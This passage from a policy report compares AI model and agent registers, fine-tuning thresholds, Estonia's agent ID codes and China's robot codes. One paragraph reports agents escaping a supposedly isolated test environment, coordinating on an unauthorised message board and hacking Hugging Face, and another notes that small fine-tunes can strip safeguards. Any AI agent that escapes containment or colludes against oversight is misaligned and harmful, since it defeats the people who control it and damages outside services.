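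The register would therefore depend on records made during training. The developer of Wren could declare which models supplied its training data and roughly how much came from each. The company that runs Merlin would have a record of the account that sent millions of questions, although it might not know what the customer did with the answers. If the developer ran a downloaded copy of Merlin, the company would have no such record.

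### When does a changed model need a new entry?

A child who grows up and learns a profession keeps the same record in the population register. A model can change much more, and another company may be responsible for the change. In the five-field number, any new weights get a new version number, and a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a developer with its own number. It is harder to decide when that company should take on all the duties of a developer, such as testing the model and documenting its training.

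The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only its modification, so it does not have to document the original training.

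If a company does not know how much computing went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold is one third of a fixed amount, which is 10²⁵ operations if the original is in the Act's highest risk class and 10²³ if it is not. The Commission treats later training by the original provider as part of the same model's life, so a developer can retrain its own model without legally creating a new one. The Commission described the threshold as indicative and left room to change it, so a company close to the limit should check the current guidelines instead of relying on the 2025 figures.

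Suppose Plover took 6 × 10²³ operations to train. The threshold is 2 × 10²³. Most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so the hospital group that made Knot would not become a provider. Now suppose four companies in turn each train the previous company's model with another 1.8 × 10²³ operations.

| Company | Added computing as a share of Plover's | As a share of all computing before it | Total added since Plover |
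|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 23% | 60% |
| Third | 30% | 19% | 90% |
| Fourth | 30% | 16% | 120% |

If each company counts only its own training, none crosses the threshold, whether it compares that training with Plover's or with that of the model it received. Yet the last model has had more training since Plover than Plover had in total.

Something similar has happened with real models, although they are older than the rule and probably too small for it to apply. According to Zhu and colleagues, Llemma had 750 billion tokens of further training after Llama 2, or 37.5 per cent as much as Llama 2 itself. Meta first trained Llama 2 on roughly 500 billion of those tokens to make Code Llama, a programming model, and other researchers then trained Code Llama further to make Llemma. Each step used less than a third as many tokens as Llama 2's own training, but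 together they used more than a third.

The computing power used to retrain a model is also a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model before they release it, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo this. If each example has 1,000 tokens, 100 examples equal about one twenty-millionth of the training data for a model that learned from 2 trillion tokens, yet the retrained model may be far more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also describe experiments in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

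A merge would almost never cross the threshold. Distillation does not fit the rule well either, because the student, Wren, is not a modified copy of its teacher, Merlin. It would be natural to treat Wren as a new model and judge it by its own training, but a small student can then fall below the limits while having much of its teacher's skill.

Still, the one-third rule is practical. A company can calculate how much computing power it will use before it starts, and the rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork meant for large developers. A threshold based on behaviour would be closer to what matters, but somebody would have to test both models, and the result would depend on the test questions. A threshold based on the similarity of the files, as in *AI Identification*, would have the same weakness as one based on computing power.

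A register could avoid relying on one threshold by separating registration from a developer's full duties. Any company that releases or deploys a changed model would get a number and report the parent models, the method and the computing used. The full duties would apply when the total computing since the last fully documented ancestor exceeded one third of Plover's. In the chain above, the second company would reach 60 per cent and have to document its model, including what the first company did. The count would then start again, and the fourth company would cross the limit next. The full duties would also apply, regardless of the computing used, if a company removed safeguards or if its model did clearly worse on a standard set of safety tests.

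The short entries would have to be automatic. By 2025 developers were adding more than 100,000 models to Hugging Face every month, according to Horwitz and colleagues. At ten minutes per model, registering them by hand would take nearly 17,000 hours a month, or the work of more than 100 people. Software could record the parent models when a developer starts a fine-tuning run or a merge, and the registrar's staff could concentrate on spot checks and on models that many people use.

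## What do existing registers of AI models and systems record, and how complete are they?

No state yet has a register that follows a model through fine-tuning, merging and deployment, but several have taken narrower steps. China lists algorithms and chatbots, the European Union has passed a law to create a database of high-risk systems, and New York opened a register of large AI developers in November 2026. Some governments also list the AI their own offices use. Auditors have checked several of those lists, and their findings are the best evidence of how complete a wider register might be.

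### Two proposals for a register of models

In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly pointed out in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess what their competitors were building. The article proposed that each country register models above a threshold slightly beyond GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would keep the weights and the data.

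The proposal relies on a ban on deploying or using unregistered models, so customers would have to check a model's registration, as in the later design by McKernon and colleagues. The ban also makes submitting a false entry risky, because if the registrar removed a model from the register, nobody could legally use it, which would hurt most developers far more than a fine.

Hadfield and colleagues proposed keeping the disclosures confidential, arguing that protecting some commercial details would encourage innovation. A draft of the EU's AI Act at the time would instead have put models like the one behind ChatGPT in a public database. The proposed register would come with no safety standards, although lawmakers could later build a licensing system on it.

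A year later McKernon and colleagues, a team that included Hadfield, developed the idea in detail. An entry would record the developer, whether the weights were open, the model's size and architecture, the computing used to train and retrain it, the hardware, and the amount, type and origin of the training data. It would also include the model's functions, the developer's test results, how the weights are secured, and how the developer monitors the model after release. Developers already have most of this information, so the design adds little work.

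The summary list of fields doesn't include a unique number, parent models or deployments. A government could use such a register to find out who has powerful models, but an investigator starting from a harmful chatbot would first have to find out which model it used. The design also groups models into families and lets developers keep entries up to date for only the most capable members. This saves paperwork, but if a smaller model in the family caused the harm, its entry might be years out of date.

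Both proposals set the threshold above the models that already existed, so the register would start empty. Denmark, by contrast, entered its whole population in its register in 1968. Leaving out existing models would matter mainly for open-weight ones, which people can keep running long after newer models appear.

Neither design has become national law in the United States. President Biden ordered the Commerce Department in October 2023 to collect reports on the largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The laws other governments have passed since then mostly register something other than a model.

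### The European database of high-risk systems

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system must be registered depends on its use. An annex lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and police work. A company must register itself and any system for one of these uses in an EU database before putting the system on the market. The entry gives the system's name and an identifying reference, its purpose, the countries where it is available, and its status, such as on sale, withdrawn or recalled. The company must keep the entry up to date. Anyone will be able to search most of the database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can see.

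A public authority that uses one of these systems must register its own use and link it to the provider's entry. If the system has no entry, the authority may not use it, a limited version of the ban Hadfield and colleagues wanted. Most private operators have no such duties. If a bank bought software to score loan applicants, the database would show who made the software but not that the bank was using it. The chatbot that gave the bank's customer false information about a loan would probably not appear, because answering questions is not one of the listed uses.

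The database will stay nearly empty for a while. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and most of the duties of the companies that provide them. For the uses in the annex, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The postponement does not mention the part of the Act that contains the registration article, but companies have little to register until the definition applies. High-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts does not need an entry in this database. A system already on the market when the rules take effect generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so many older systems could stay out of the database for years.

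Companies may decide that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task, but they must still register it. The European Commission wanted to drop this duty, but Parliament and the member states restored it with a shorter form, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the negotiations. The duty makes the register more complete and lets officials review the claimed exceptions and question doubtful ones. Otherwise, a company could leave a system out on its own judgement without any official knowing.

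General-purpose models have a separate procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ training operations, and the Commission publishes a list of the models it places in the highest risk class. The notification is the closest thing in current law to a birth report, since it can be due while the model is still training. It covers only the largest models; Plover, the invented open-weight model that took 6 × 10²³ operations, would need about 17 times as much training to reach the threshold.

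### China's filing numbers

Since March 2022, China has required filings from companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a broad category that includes news feeds and short-video apps. Within ten working days of launching a service, the company must tell the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, what the algorithm does and where it is used, and submit a self-assessment. The company receives a filing number, which it must display on its website or app with a link to the published information. It must report any change within ten working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

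In August 2023 China extended this to generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, that companies offer to the public. These services also need a security assessment, and in practice the regulator completes its review before launch. Much of the review concerns content, including whether answers break the state's political rules. An app that sends its users' questions to a model already on file can register more simply with a local office, and must then display the model's name and filing number.

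This last rule makes the number useful outside the register, just as including the owner's personal number makes a Swedish vehicle record more useful. If a user reports a dangerous answer, the regulator can see which model the app claims to use. But the company itself writes the number on the page, and could switch to another model without changing it. The number also refers to a service, so it does not distinguish between versions of the weights.

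By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year. Local offices had registered 105 apps that used a model already on file. One would expect far more apps than models, because any company can build an app on another company's model. The low figure suggests that many apps had not registered, although some may have fallen outside the rules. The rules exempt tools that a company uses only internally and models that developers do not offer to the Chinese public. The regulator did not publish an estimate of how many services should have filed.

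China has also begun issuing identity codes for individual agents, which is a different scheme with its own numbers.

### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act created the first register in the United States for companies that build the most powerful models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state's Department of Financial Services opened the registration portal on 10 November, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

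The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Only a "large frontier developer" has to register. This is a developer that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

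*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), the registration section of the law, requires a company to file its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The register has no entries for models. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if it sells a frontier model or the information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without the contacts, and charges those companies for the cost of running the office.

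Facts about the models are recorded elsewhere. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a report on its own website with the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. A substantially modified version also needs a report, but each large developer writes its own criteria for what counts as substantial, so two companies could make the same change and only one of them report it. The office also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

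The law thus requires much of the information that a register of models would need, including some information about models before their release, but it does not bring this together under one number. An investigator who knew that a version had caused harm would have to find the report on the developer's website, and the report might not describe that version.

The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. If a large developer fails to submit a document the law requires, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are also small for such companies, which may worry more about bad publicity, since anyone can check whether a well-known developer is missing from the published list.

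### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a US Senate bill, would register companies that offer AI agents to consumers. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026. According to an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it is still before the Senate's commerce committee.

The draft AI AGENT Act, released in June, would give people the right to let an agent act for them on large online platforms, for example to shop, book travel or manage a social media account. The platforms would have to admit other companies' agents on the same terms as a human user. In return, companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office, the FTC would evaluate registered agents within 180 days, could authorise outside bodies to certify them,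 and would remove providers that repeatedly broke their duties.

Those duties resemble the ones a lawyer has towards a client. An agent could not act against its user's interests or pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific consent. It would have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user. These records would help someone find out why an agent had booked a $900 hotel room, but the draft also allowed users to have them deleted, so they might be gone before an investigator could see them.

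The registration requirement would be largely self-enforcing, because a platform could turn away any agent whose provider had not registered. Newcomers to Sweden have the same incentive to apply for a personal number before they try to open a bank account. But a platform can turn away an agent only if it can tell the agent from a human user. An agent that controls its user's browser looks to the platform like the user, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address this kind of agent.

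Warner presented the bill on the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the incident as a reason for registration and better records. But the proposed register would not have listed these agents, because they were part of an internal test, no consumer had authorised them, and they did not ask Hugging Face for access.

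### How the four regimes compare

The table sets out the rules for each register. The last column describes a bill that may still change.

| | EU database | China's filings | New York | AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit registered | High-risk system; also its use by a public authority | Algorithm or generative AI service | Large frontier developer | Provider of consumer agents |
| Identifier | System name and reference | Filing number | Company name | None set; a federal agency would identify standards for verifying agents |
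| Trigger | Before sale or first use | Algorithms within 10 working days of launch; generative AI before launch in practice | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Before access to a large platform |
| Duty to update | Yes, continuously | Within 10 working days | Every two years, and after a sale or material change | Left to FTC rules |
| Duty to report withdrawal | Yes, as a change of status | Within 20 working days | None specifically | Left to FTC rules |
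| Public access | Most entries | Published lists | List of developers, without contacts | Left to FTC rules |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most providers | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension of the service | $1,000 a day; larger penalties in court | Removal; penalties for each affected user |

For a company with a turnover of €500 million, the maximum European fine is €15 million, while the largest Chinese fine is about $14,000. The Chinese regulator can also suspend the service, which is a greater threat than the fine.

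The next table marks which features of a population register each regime has.

| Feature of a population register | EU database | China's filings | New York | AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official unique number | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory reports of changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Entries closed when the thing ends | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Independent informant, like the hospital at a birth | No | No | No | No |
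| Other organisations rely on the entry | Partly, public authorities | Partly, apps | No | Yes, platforms |
| Links to parents | No | No | No | No |

China's filings come closest to a population register, since each has a number and companies must report changes and closure by set deadlines. None of the four registers routinely receives reports from anyone but the company concerned. If a company doesn't report something, the registrar has to find out from a complaint, an inspection or the news.

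Plover shows how much the regimes leave out. Its training falls far below the European and New York thresholds for large models, so its developer would not have to report it under either. If a clinic in Ohio downloaded the weights and used them to recommend doses of a heart drug, the clinic would not have to register under any of the four regimes. China would require a filing only if somebody offered Plover to the public there.

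### What auditors found in public-sector registers

New York's register may be nearly complete from the start, because few companies have both the computing power and the revenue to qualify, and most of them are well known. The lists that governments keep of their own AI are a better guide to how complete a register with thousands of possible entries would be. These lists should be easier to complete than a register of private companies, because the state both keeps the register and operates the systems, and its offices have less reason to worry about competitors.

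The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on a survey of 70 government organisations, which had 433 AI systems, including experiments. Only 5 per cent of these, about 22 systems, were in the register. The register had several hundred entries at the time, but many were for local governments or for simple algorithms that were not AI. A register can therefore be long and still omit most of the AI systems an investigator is looking for. No law required the organisations to register their systems, which probably explains much of the gap.

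Britain made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. A record describes a tool, its purpose, its owner, the data it uses and how people check its results. By January 2025 departments and other bodies had published 33 records, which the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised as too few. An earlier National Audit Office survey had found 74 uses of AI already running in the government bodies that replied. These figures can't be used to calculate the share of uses that had a record, because some of the 74 were internal tools that did not need one and some of the 33 records came from bodies outside the survey. Still, 33 was a small number for a government that was promoting AI throughout its services.

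US federal agencies have had to publish yearly inventories of their AI since a 2020 executive order. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 23 agencies. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five of those gave complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors in their data. A year later the agencies' inventories listed more than 1,700 uses, more than twice as many as the previous year's inventories. The increase may reflect wider use of AI, better reporting or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone. The public inventories also leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where some of the most consequential uses are likely to be.

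These figures date from 2022 to early 2025, and the registers have grown since. The Dutch audit tested whether systems were missing, while the American one mostly tested whether existing entries were correct. Even so, 95 per cent of the AI systems in the Dutch survey had no entry, far above Sweden's error rate of two to three per cent.

Part of the difference is that hardly anything depends on the entry, so a Dutch ministry could run an unregistered AI system without any trouble. An office also may not know it has AI, because a supplier can add an AI feature to software the office bought years ago, and nobody there may think of it as a new system.

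The auditors could estimate what was missing only because they had a second list. Registrars could routinely make the same kind of estimate, using a simple version of the method that Santos and colleagues applied to emigrants. Suppose a register has 100 entries, an independent survey finds 200 systems, and 40 systems are in both. The survey found 40 per cent of the registered systems. If it found the same share of all systems, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4, or 500, and the register is 20 per cent complete. The estimate assumes that being in one list does not make a system more likely to be in the other. Systems that an office does not recognise as AI would be missing from both, so the true total would probably be higher.

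### Can an incomplete register still be useful?

Hadfield and colleagues expected most companies that register to mean no harm. They saw this as an advantage because, if honest developers register, those who don't would stand out and the police could look at them more closely.

Whether this works depends on how many honest developers register. Suppose 20 of a country's 1,000 developers are planning something illegal, and two of those 20 register to look respectable. The table shows what an investigator would find among the unregistered developers.

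| Honest developers who register | Honest developers outside the register | Dishonest developers outside the register | Dishonest share of those outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49 | 18 | 27% |
| 60% | 392 | 18 | 4% |
| 5% | 931 | 18 | 2% |

In the first case, more than a quarter of the unregistered developers are dishonest, and checking all 67 would be feasible. In the last case, honest developers register as rarely as the Dutch offices did. Dishonest developers are then about as common among the unregistered as in the whole country, so being unregistered is little or no evidence of dishonesty. The argument is therefore strong for a register that is already nearly complete, but not for a new voluntary one.

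It also assumes that the investigator can find the unregistered developers. The police can't tell from a register who is missing from it, so they would again need a second list, such as the customers of companies that rent out chips. The ban on using unregistered models could help, because a business could report a supplier that had no proof of registration.

An incomplete register can still be useful. The government can warn the operators it knows about. A company's entry gives a court an address and a person to contact, and McKernon and colleagues note that corporate registers already support lawsuits in this way. Officials who run a small register also learn how AI companies work, which Hadfield and colleagues considered valuable preparation for later rules. It is also easier to prove that a company failed to register than that its model caused a particular harm, so the authorities can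 act earlier.

A partial register can be worse than none for checking whether an algorithm was involved in a decision. A woman whose benefit claim has been refused might search the Dutch register, find nothing, reasonably conclude that an official made the decision alone, and give up a good appeal. Registrars could reduce this risk by publishing an estimate of the missing entries next to the search box, much as Skatteverket publishes estimates of who is missing from the population register.

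## How do the identity codes of Estonia and China for agents and robots work?

The registers in force today list models, services or companies, so a bank couldn't use them to find out whose agent has just asked to move money. Estonia has a population register and wants to solve this by extending the ID numbers it gives people to the software that acts for them. China has published guidance on identity codes for agents and has a 29-digit code for humanoid robots.

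### Estonia's personal code

Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code, the *isikukood*. The first digit gives the holder's sex and century of birth, and the other ten follow the same pattern as a Swedish number. In the sample code 37605030299, the 3 stands for a man born in the 1900s, and 760503 gives his date of birth, 3 May 1976.

State registers, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under this code. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) compares it to an address. When two government computers exchange data about somebody, the code identifies that person. These exchanges happen several billion times a year over a shared network called X-Road, mostly without human involvement. Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, but the essay gives his personal view, not official policy.

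The code is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists. To log in or sign a document, an Estonian needs a PIN and a credential, such as an ID card or the phone-based Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. According to Ilves, a thief who knows only somebody's code can do nothing with it. Danish offices and shops had trouble because some accepted the number alone as proof of identity. Estonians log in with their credentials nearly 500 million times a year, about once a day per resident, and give more than 100 million legally binding digital signatures.

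### Records of who may act for whom

Estonia also keeps digital records of who may act for someone else. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in as herself, and the tax office's computer checks what the company has allowed her to do. A parent can log in the same way to see a child's prescriptions. In a company's bank account, one employee might be allowed to view payments and another to prepare them, while only a board member can approve large ones.

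Ilves describes each of these permissions, or mandates, as a link between two codes. The record shows who gives the permission, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. Permissions can be very narrow, and Ilves found at least 191 separate ones he could grant for tax and customs reporting alone.

These records have no entry for a program that does the accountant's work. If the program uses its owner's login, the tax office sees only the owner, and the program can do whatever the owner can. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) presents the plan as a way for people to use an agent without handing over their whole digital identity.

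### A second code for a person's software

Under the design Ilves described in August 2026, a person could ask for a second code, for an agent, in the same format as the personal code. The working assumption was that it would begin with 9, which no person's code does because the digits 1 to 8 cover everyone born from 1800 to 2199. A clerk could therefore recognise an agent code by its first digit, and software built for eleven digits could store it. A separate register would link each code to its owner.

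Ilves calls the code a "digital twin" of the person, although he asks readers for a better term. It would not refer to any particular program, so the owner could connect one or several agents to it and later replace them without changing the code. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, a former government chief information officer, who points out that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day.

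A rough calculation supports Kotka's point. A code that begins with 9 and ends with a check digit has nine digits in between, which allow one billion codes. If each of Estonia's roughly 1.4 million residents ran 24 agents, each in 24 versions, and every version needed its own code, they would use about 800 million codes. The series would run out within days if people kept changing versions. With one code per person, they would use 1.4 million.

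The nine digits allow one billion codes only if they contain no facts about the owner. If six of them gave the owner's date of birth, there would be only about 36 million codes, and correcting the date would make the code wrong, as it does in Sweden. The register already links the code to the owner, so there is little reason to include the date.

### An agent prepares a tax return

Suppose a man called Jaan has the sample code above, works for a school and rents out a flat. He registers the agent code 90000000412. In February he logs in to the tax office's website with his ID card and gives this code permission to read his income data and prepare his tax return until 30 April. He keeps the right to submit the return himself. He then connects a tax program to the code.

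The program proves to the tax office that it may use the code 90000000412. The tax office looks up the owner, finds Jaan's mandate, and checks every request against it.

| Date | Request made with the agent code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Read the wages that the school reported | Allowed |
| 20 February | Enter €4,800 in rent from the flat | Allowed |
| 20 February | Submit the return | Refused, because the mandate covers only preparation |
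| 20 February | Send the refund to a new bank account | Refused, because the mandate does not cover it |
| 3 May | Read the return again | Refused, because the mandate has ended |

Jaan reads the draft on 21 February and signs it with his ID card. The tax office's log would contain the agent code beside the rent and Jaan's personal code beside the signature. If the rent should have been €8,400, the log would show that software had entered the wrong figure and Jaan had approved it.

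The next table compares this with two ways of filing that are already possible.

| | A program uses Jaan's login | An accountant files for Jaan | A program uses Jaan's agent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears to be acting | Jaan | The accountant, for Jaan | Jaan's software |
| What it or she may do | Anything Jaan may do on the site | What the mandate allows | What the mandate allows |
| When the permission ends | When the session ends | On the date in the mandate | On the date in the mandate |
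| People the tax office can question | Jaan | Jaan and the accountant | Jaan |

An agent code limits what software may do on someone's behalf, just as a mandate limits what an accountant may do. Unlike an accountant, however, the software is not a second person who can be held responsible for the work.

The code also doesn't show which program Jaan used. If he replaced it with a rival product in March, both his code and his mandate would stay the same. This is convenient for Jaan but makes an investigator's work harder. Suppose a faulty update causes one tax program to leave out the rent on 4,000 people's returns. The tax office would see the same mistake under 4,000 agent codes with different owners, and would have to ask the owners which program they had used. A field for the product and version in each log entry would solve this, although the tax office would have to rely on the program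 to fill it in correctly.

The five-field number proposed earlier for a bank's chatbot identifies the software but not the permission under which an agent acts, so the two numbers would complement each other.

### From the June announcement to the October draft

Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal's government announced the plan for "AI ID codes" on 17 June 2026, after an advisory board called Eesti.ai proposed it. According to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), the codes would let an agent act for a person, company or other organisation. Owners could limit the agent to viewing data, or let it prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a set limit.

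The first descriptions made the codes sound like identities for the agents themselves. Michal called the proposal an "AI personal identification code" in a social media post that ERR News's *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reproduces. Ilves complains that most of the press misunderstood the plan, and cites a Bloomberg headline about legal rights for bots. He stresses that Estonia does not currently aim to give agents rights or legal personhood.

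By October the ministry of economic affairs had drafted a law, and it gave other authorities and experts 12 days to comment. *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, describes criticism from practitioners, state bodies and lawyers, while the other ministries kept quiet.

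The draft was narrower than the June plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, reports that the ministry had first wanted to let companies register agents and let each person register several. Under the draft, only individuals could register agents, and each could have only one. The government would see how this worked before going further.

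Starting small makes mistakes easier to correct, but leaving out companies excludes some of the most obvious uses. The June announcement gave compiling reports and preparing declarations as examples of agents' work, and companies do a lot of both. A firm whose agent files its monthly tax forms would have to keep its present arrangements unless a later law covers companies.

The limit of one agent also makes it harder to keep permissions separate. Suppose Jaan uses one program for his taxes and another to book flights. If he connects both to the same code, the flight program might be able to use the tax mandate and read his income. The tax office could prevent this only if it could tell the two programs apart, which the agent code alone does not allow. If he connects only the tax program, the flight program stays outside the system. Yet the minister of economic affairs, Liina Vahtras, used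 flight bookings to explain why the state should regulate agents. She considers it a security risk that people give such agents their credit card details.

### Cybernetica's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, and warned that the law could be dangerous if parliament adopted it in that form. It advised the ministries not to approve the draft. According to Daily Baltic, no ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

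Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, pointed out that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent also needs a strong way to prove its identity and sign, comparable to an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. Ansper warned that an agent with weak protection and broad permissions could lower the security of the whole system.

Jaan's tax program shows why this is difficult. Jaan protects his ID card with a PIN that only he knows. His agent may have to work while he is asleep, so its secret key has to be somewhere the program can use it without him typing a PIN. A criminal who takes over Jaan's laptop may then be able to use the key too. With the narrow mandate above, the criminal could read Jaan's income and spoil the draft return but could not submit it. If Jaan had given the code every permission he has, the criminal could do nearly everything Jaan can.

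The risk therefore depends on how well the key is protected and how much the owner allows the agent to do. Today, somebody who logs in with an ID card and then lets an agent control the browser gives it broad access, but only until the session ends. An agent code with narrow limits would be safer, while one with weak protection and permanent, broad permissions could be worse, because a criminal could use it without anyone logging in.

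The government could reduce the danger by setting limits that owners can't remove. For example, it could prevent agents from using their codes to change a bank account or sign a contract, and it could end every mandate after a year. These limits would make agents somewhat less convenient to use, and a few people would continue to lend agents their own login to avoid the limits.

Vahtras replied to the critics that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give AI agents identities of their own. This is closer to Ilves's description of a second code for a person than to the government's June announcement. It does not answer Ansper's objection, because the agent needs secure credentials whoever the code belongs to.

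The codes may also not reliably distinguish people from machines. The tax office can be fairly sure that software sent a request made under an agent code, but a request under Jaan's personal code may come from Jaan or from an agent using his login. The draft would make registering an agent code optional, so some people will not do it. The AI AGENT Act in the United States has the same difficulty with agents that control their users' browsers. The missing registrations would matter less if unregistered agents were at a disadvantage, for example if banks refunded a mistaken payment only when the agent had used its own code.

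### The bill after 12 November

Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it amends the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code. The stated aim is to show whether a person or their agent acted, and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and connected to that person. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) reports that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt.

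With cabinet approval, the government can send the bill to the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, but little time remains. The next election is in March 2027, and any bill the current parliament has not passed by the end of its term lapses. In October the justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, estimated that another bill, on equal opportunities, would have to arrive by November for parliament to consider it at a normal pace (Daily Baltic, *Pakosta wants equal opportunities bill passed before parliament term ends*, 2026). By that estimate, the agent bill left the cabinet just in time for a normal debate, with almost no room for delay. If it lapses, a new government would have to reintroduce it.

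### China's guidance on codes for agents

China's national guidance series GB/Z 185-2026 includes parts on identity codes for agents and on managing those identities. The Chinese code refers to the software agent, while Estonia's refers to a person's connection with whatever software that person uses.

GB/Z means that the series is voluntary. Chinese national standards marked GB are mandatory and those marked GB/T are recommended, while GB/Z marks a technical guide, often for a field that is still changing quickly. A company can ignore the guide without breaking the law, whereas China requires filings for public chatbots. But voluntary codes can spread if enough organisations ask for them. For example, a large shopping platform could refuse agents without a code, or a government office could require one from its suppliers.

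Unlike Estonia's code, a code for the agent itself makes a faulty program easy to trace. If 4,000 people used the same faulty tax program, the tax office could identify it immediately from the code in its log. But the registrar has to decide what counts as one agent, as in any register of software. If a travel company runs 200 copies of its booking agent, the registrar has to decide whether they share one code or each get their own. If the code changes whenever the company replaces the agent's model, hotels that knew the old code have to learn a new one.

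Managing identities after issuing them is just as important. If somebody steals the booking agent's key, the registrar should be able to suspend the agent's code the same day and restore it when the company has a new key. If the registrar could only cancel codes, the company would have to apply for a new code, and the agent's earlier record would be under the old one.

In the United States, too, an intelligence official called for a common system in August 2026, which the press reported as a proposal for a "birth certificate" for agents. The comparison is slightly misleading, because a bank that receives a request from an agent needs a number and a credential more than a certificate.

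### A 29-digit code for humanoid robots

China's code for humanoid robots has 29 digits and is meant to follow each machine from manufacture to recycling. Because a robot has a body, this code is closer to a personal number than the other AI codes discussed so far.

Because a robot has a body, it avoids the problems that copying causes for software, and an inspector can compare it with its register entry. The factory can give the robot a code when it is built, and a recycler can report dismantling it. A robot abandoned in a warehouse would still be a problem for the register, as is a person who leaves Sweden without telling anyone.

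The code is far longer than it needs to be to tell robots apart, since nine digits would be enough for a billion of them. A longer code has room for facts such as the manufacturer, product type and date. Sweden's trouble with birth dates suggests that these should be facts that can't change after manufacture, such as the factory and production date, rather than the owner or software version.

Robots' bodies can also change in ways that human bodies can't. A repair shop might replace a robot's arms one year and its torso the next, then use the old torso to repair another robot, so the registrar would have to decide which part carries the identity. The main frame would be a reasonable choice if workshops replace it least often, but two robots could still end up with the same code if a dishonest repairer moved the label.

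The more serious limit is that a robot's behavior may have little to do with its body. Suppose a warehouse has 50 humanoid robots, all controlled by the same model, and an update makes them grip boxes too loosely. One robot drops a box on a worker's foot. An inspector can use the robot's code to identify it, but will find nothing wrong with its hands. The inspector also has to find out which model version was running when the box fell and which other robots had received it. If the cause were a batch of weak finger motors, the codes would be much more useful, because the manufacturer could use them to list every robot that contained one.

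The entry for a robot should therefore include a dated list of the model versions it has used. An operator that updates 50 robots every two weeks would create 1,300 new lines a year, which software could send automatically.

### A relation, an agent and a body

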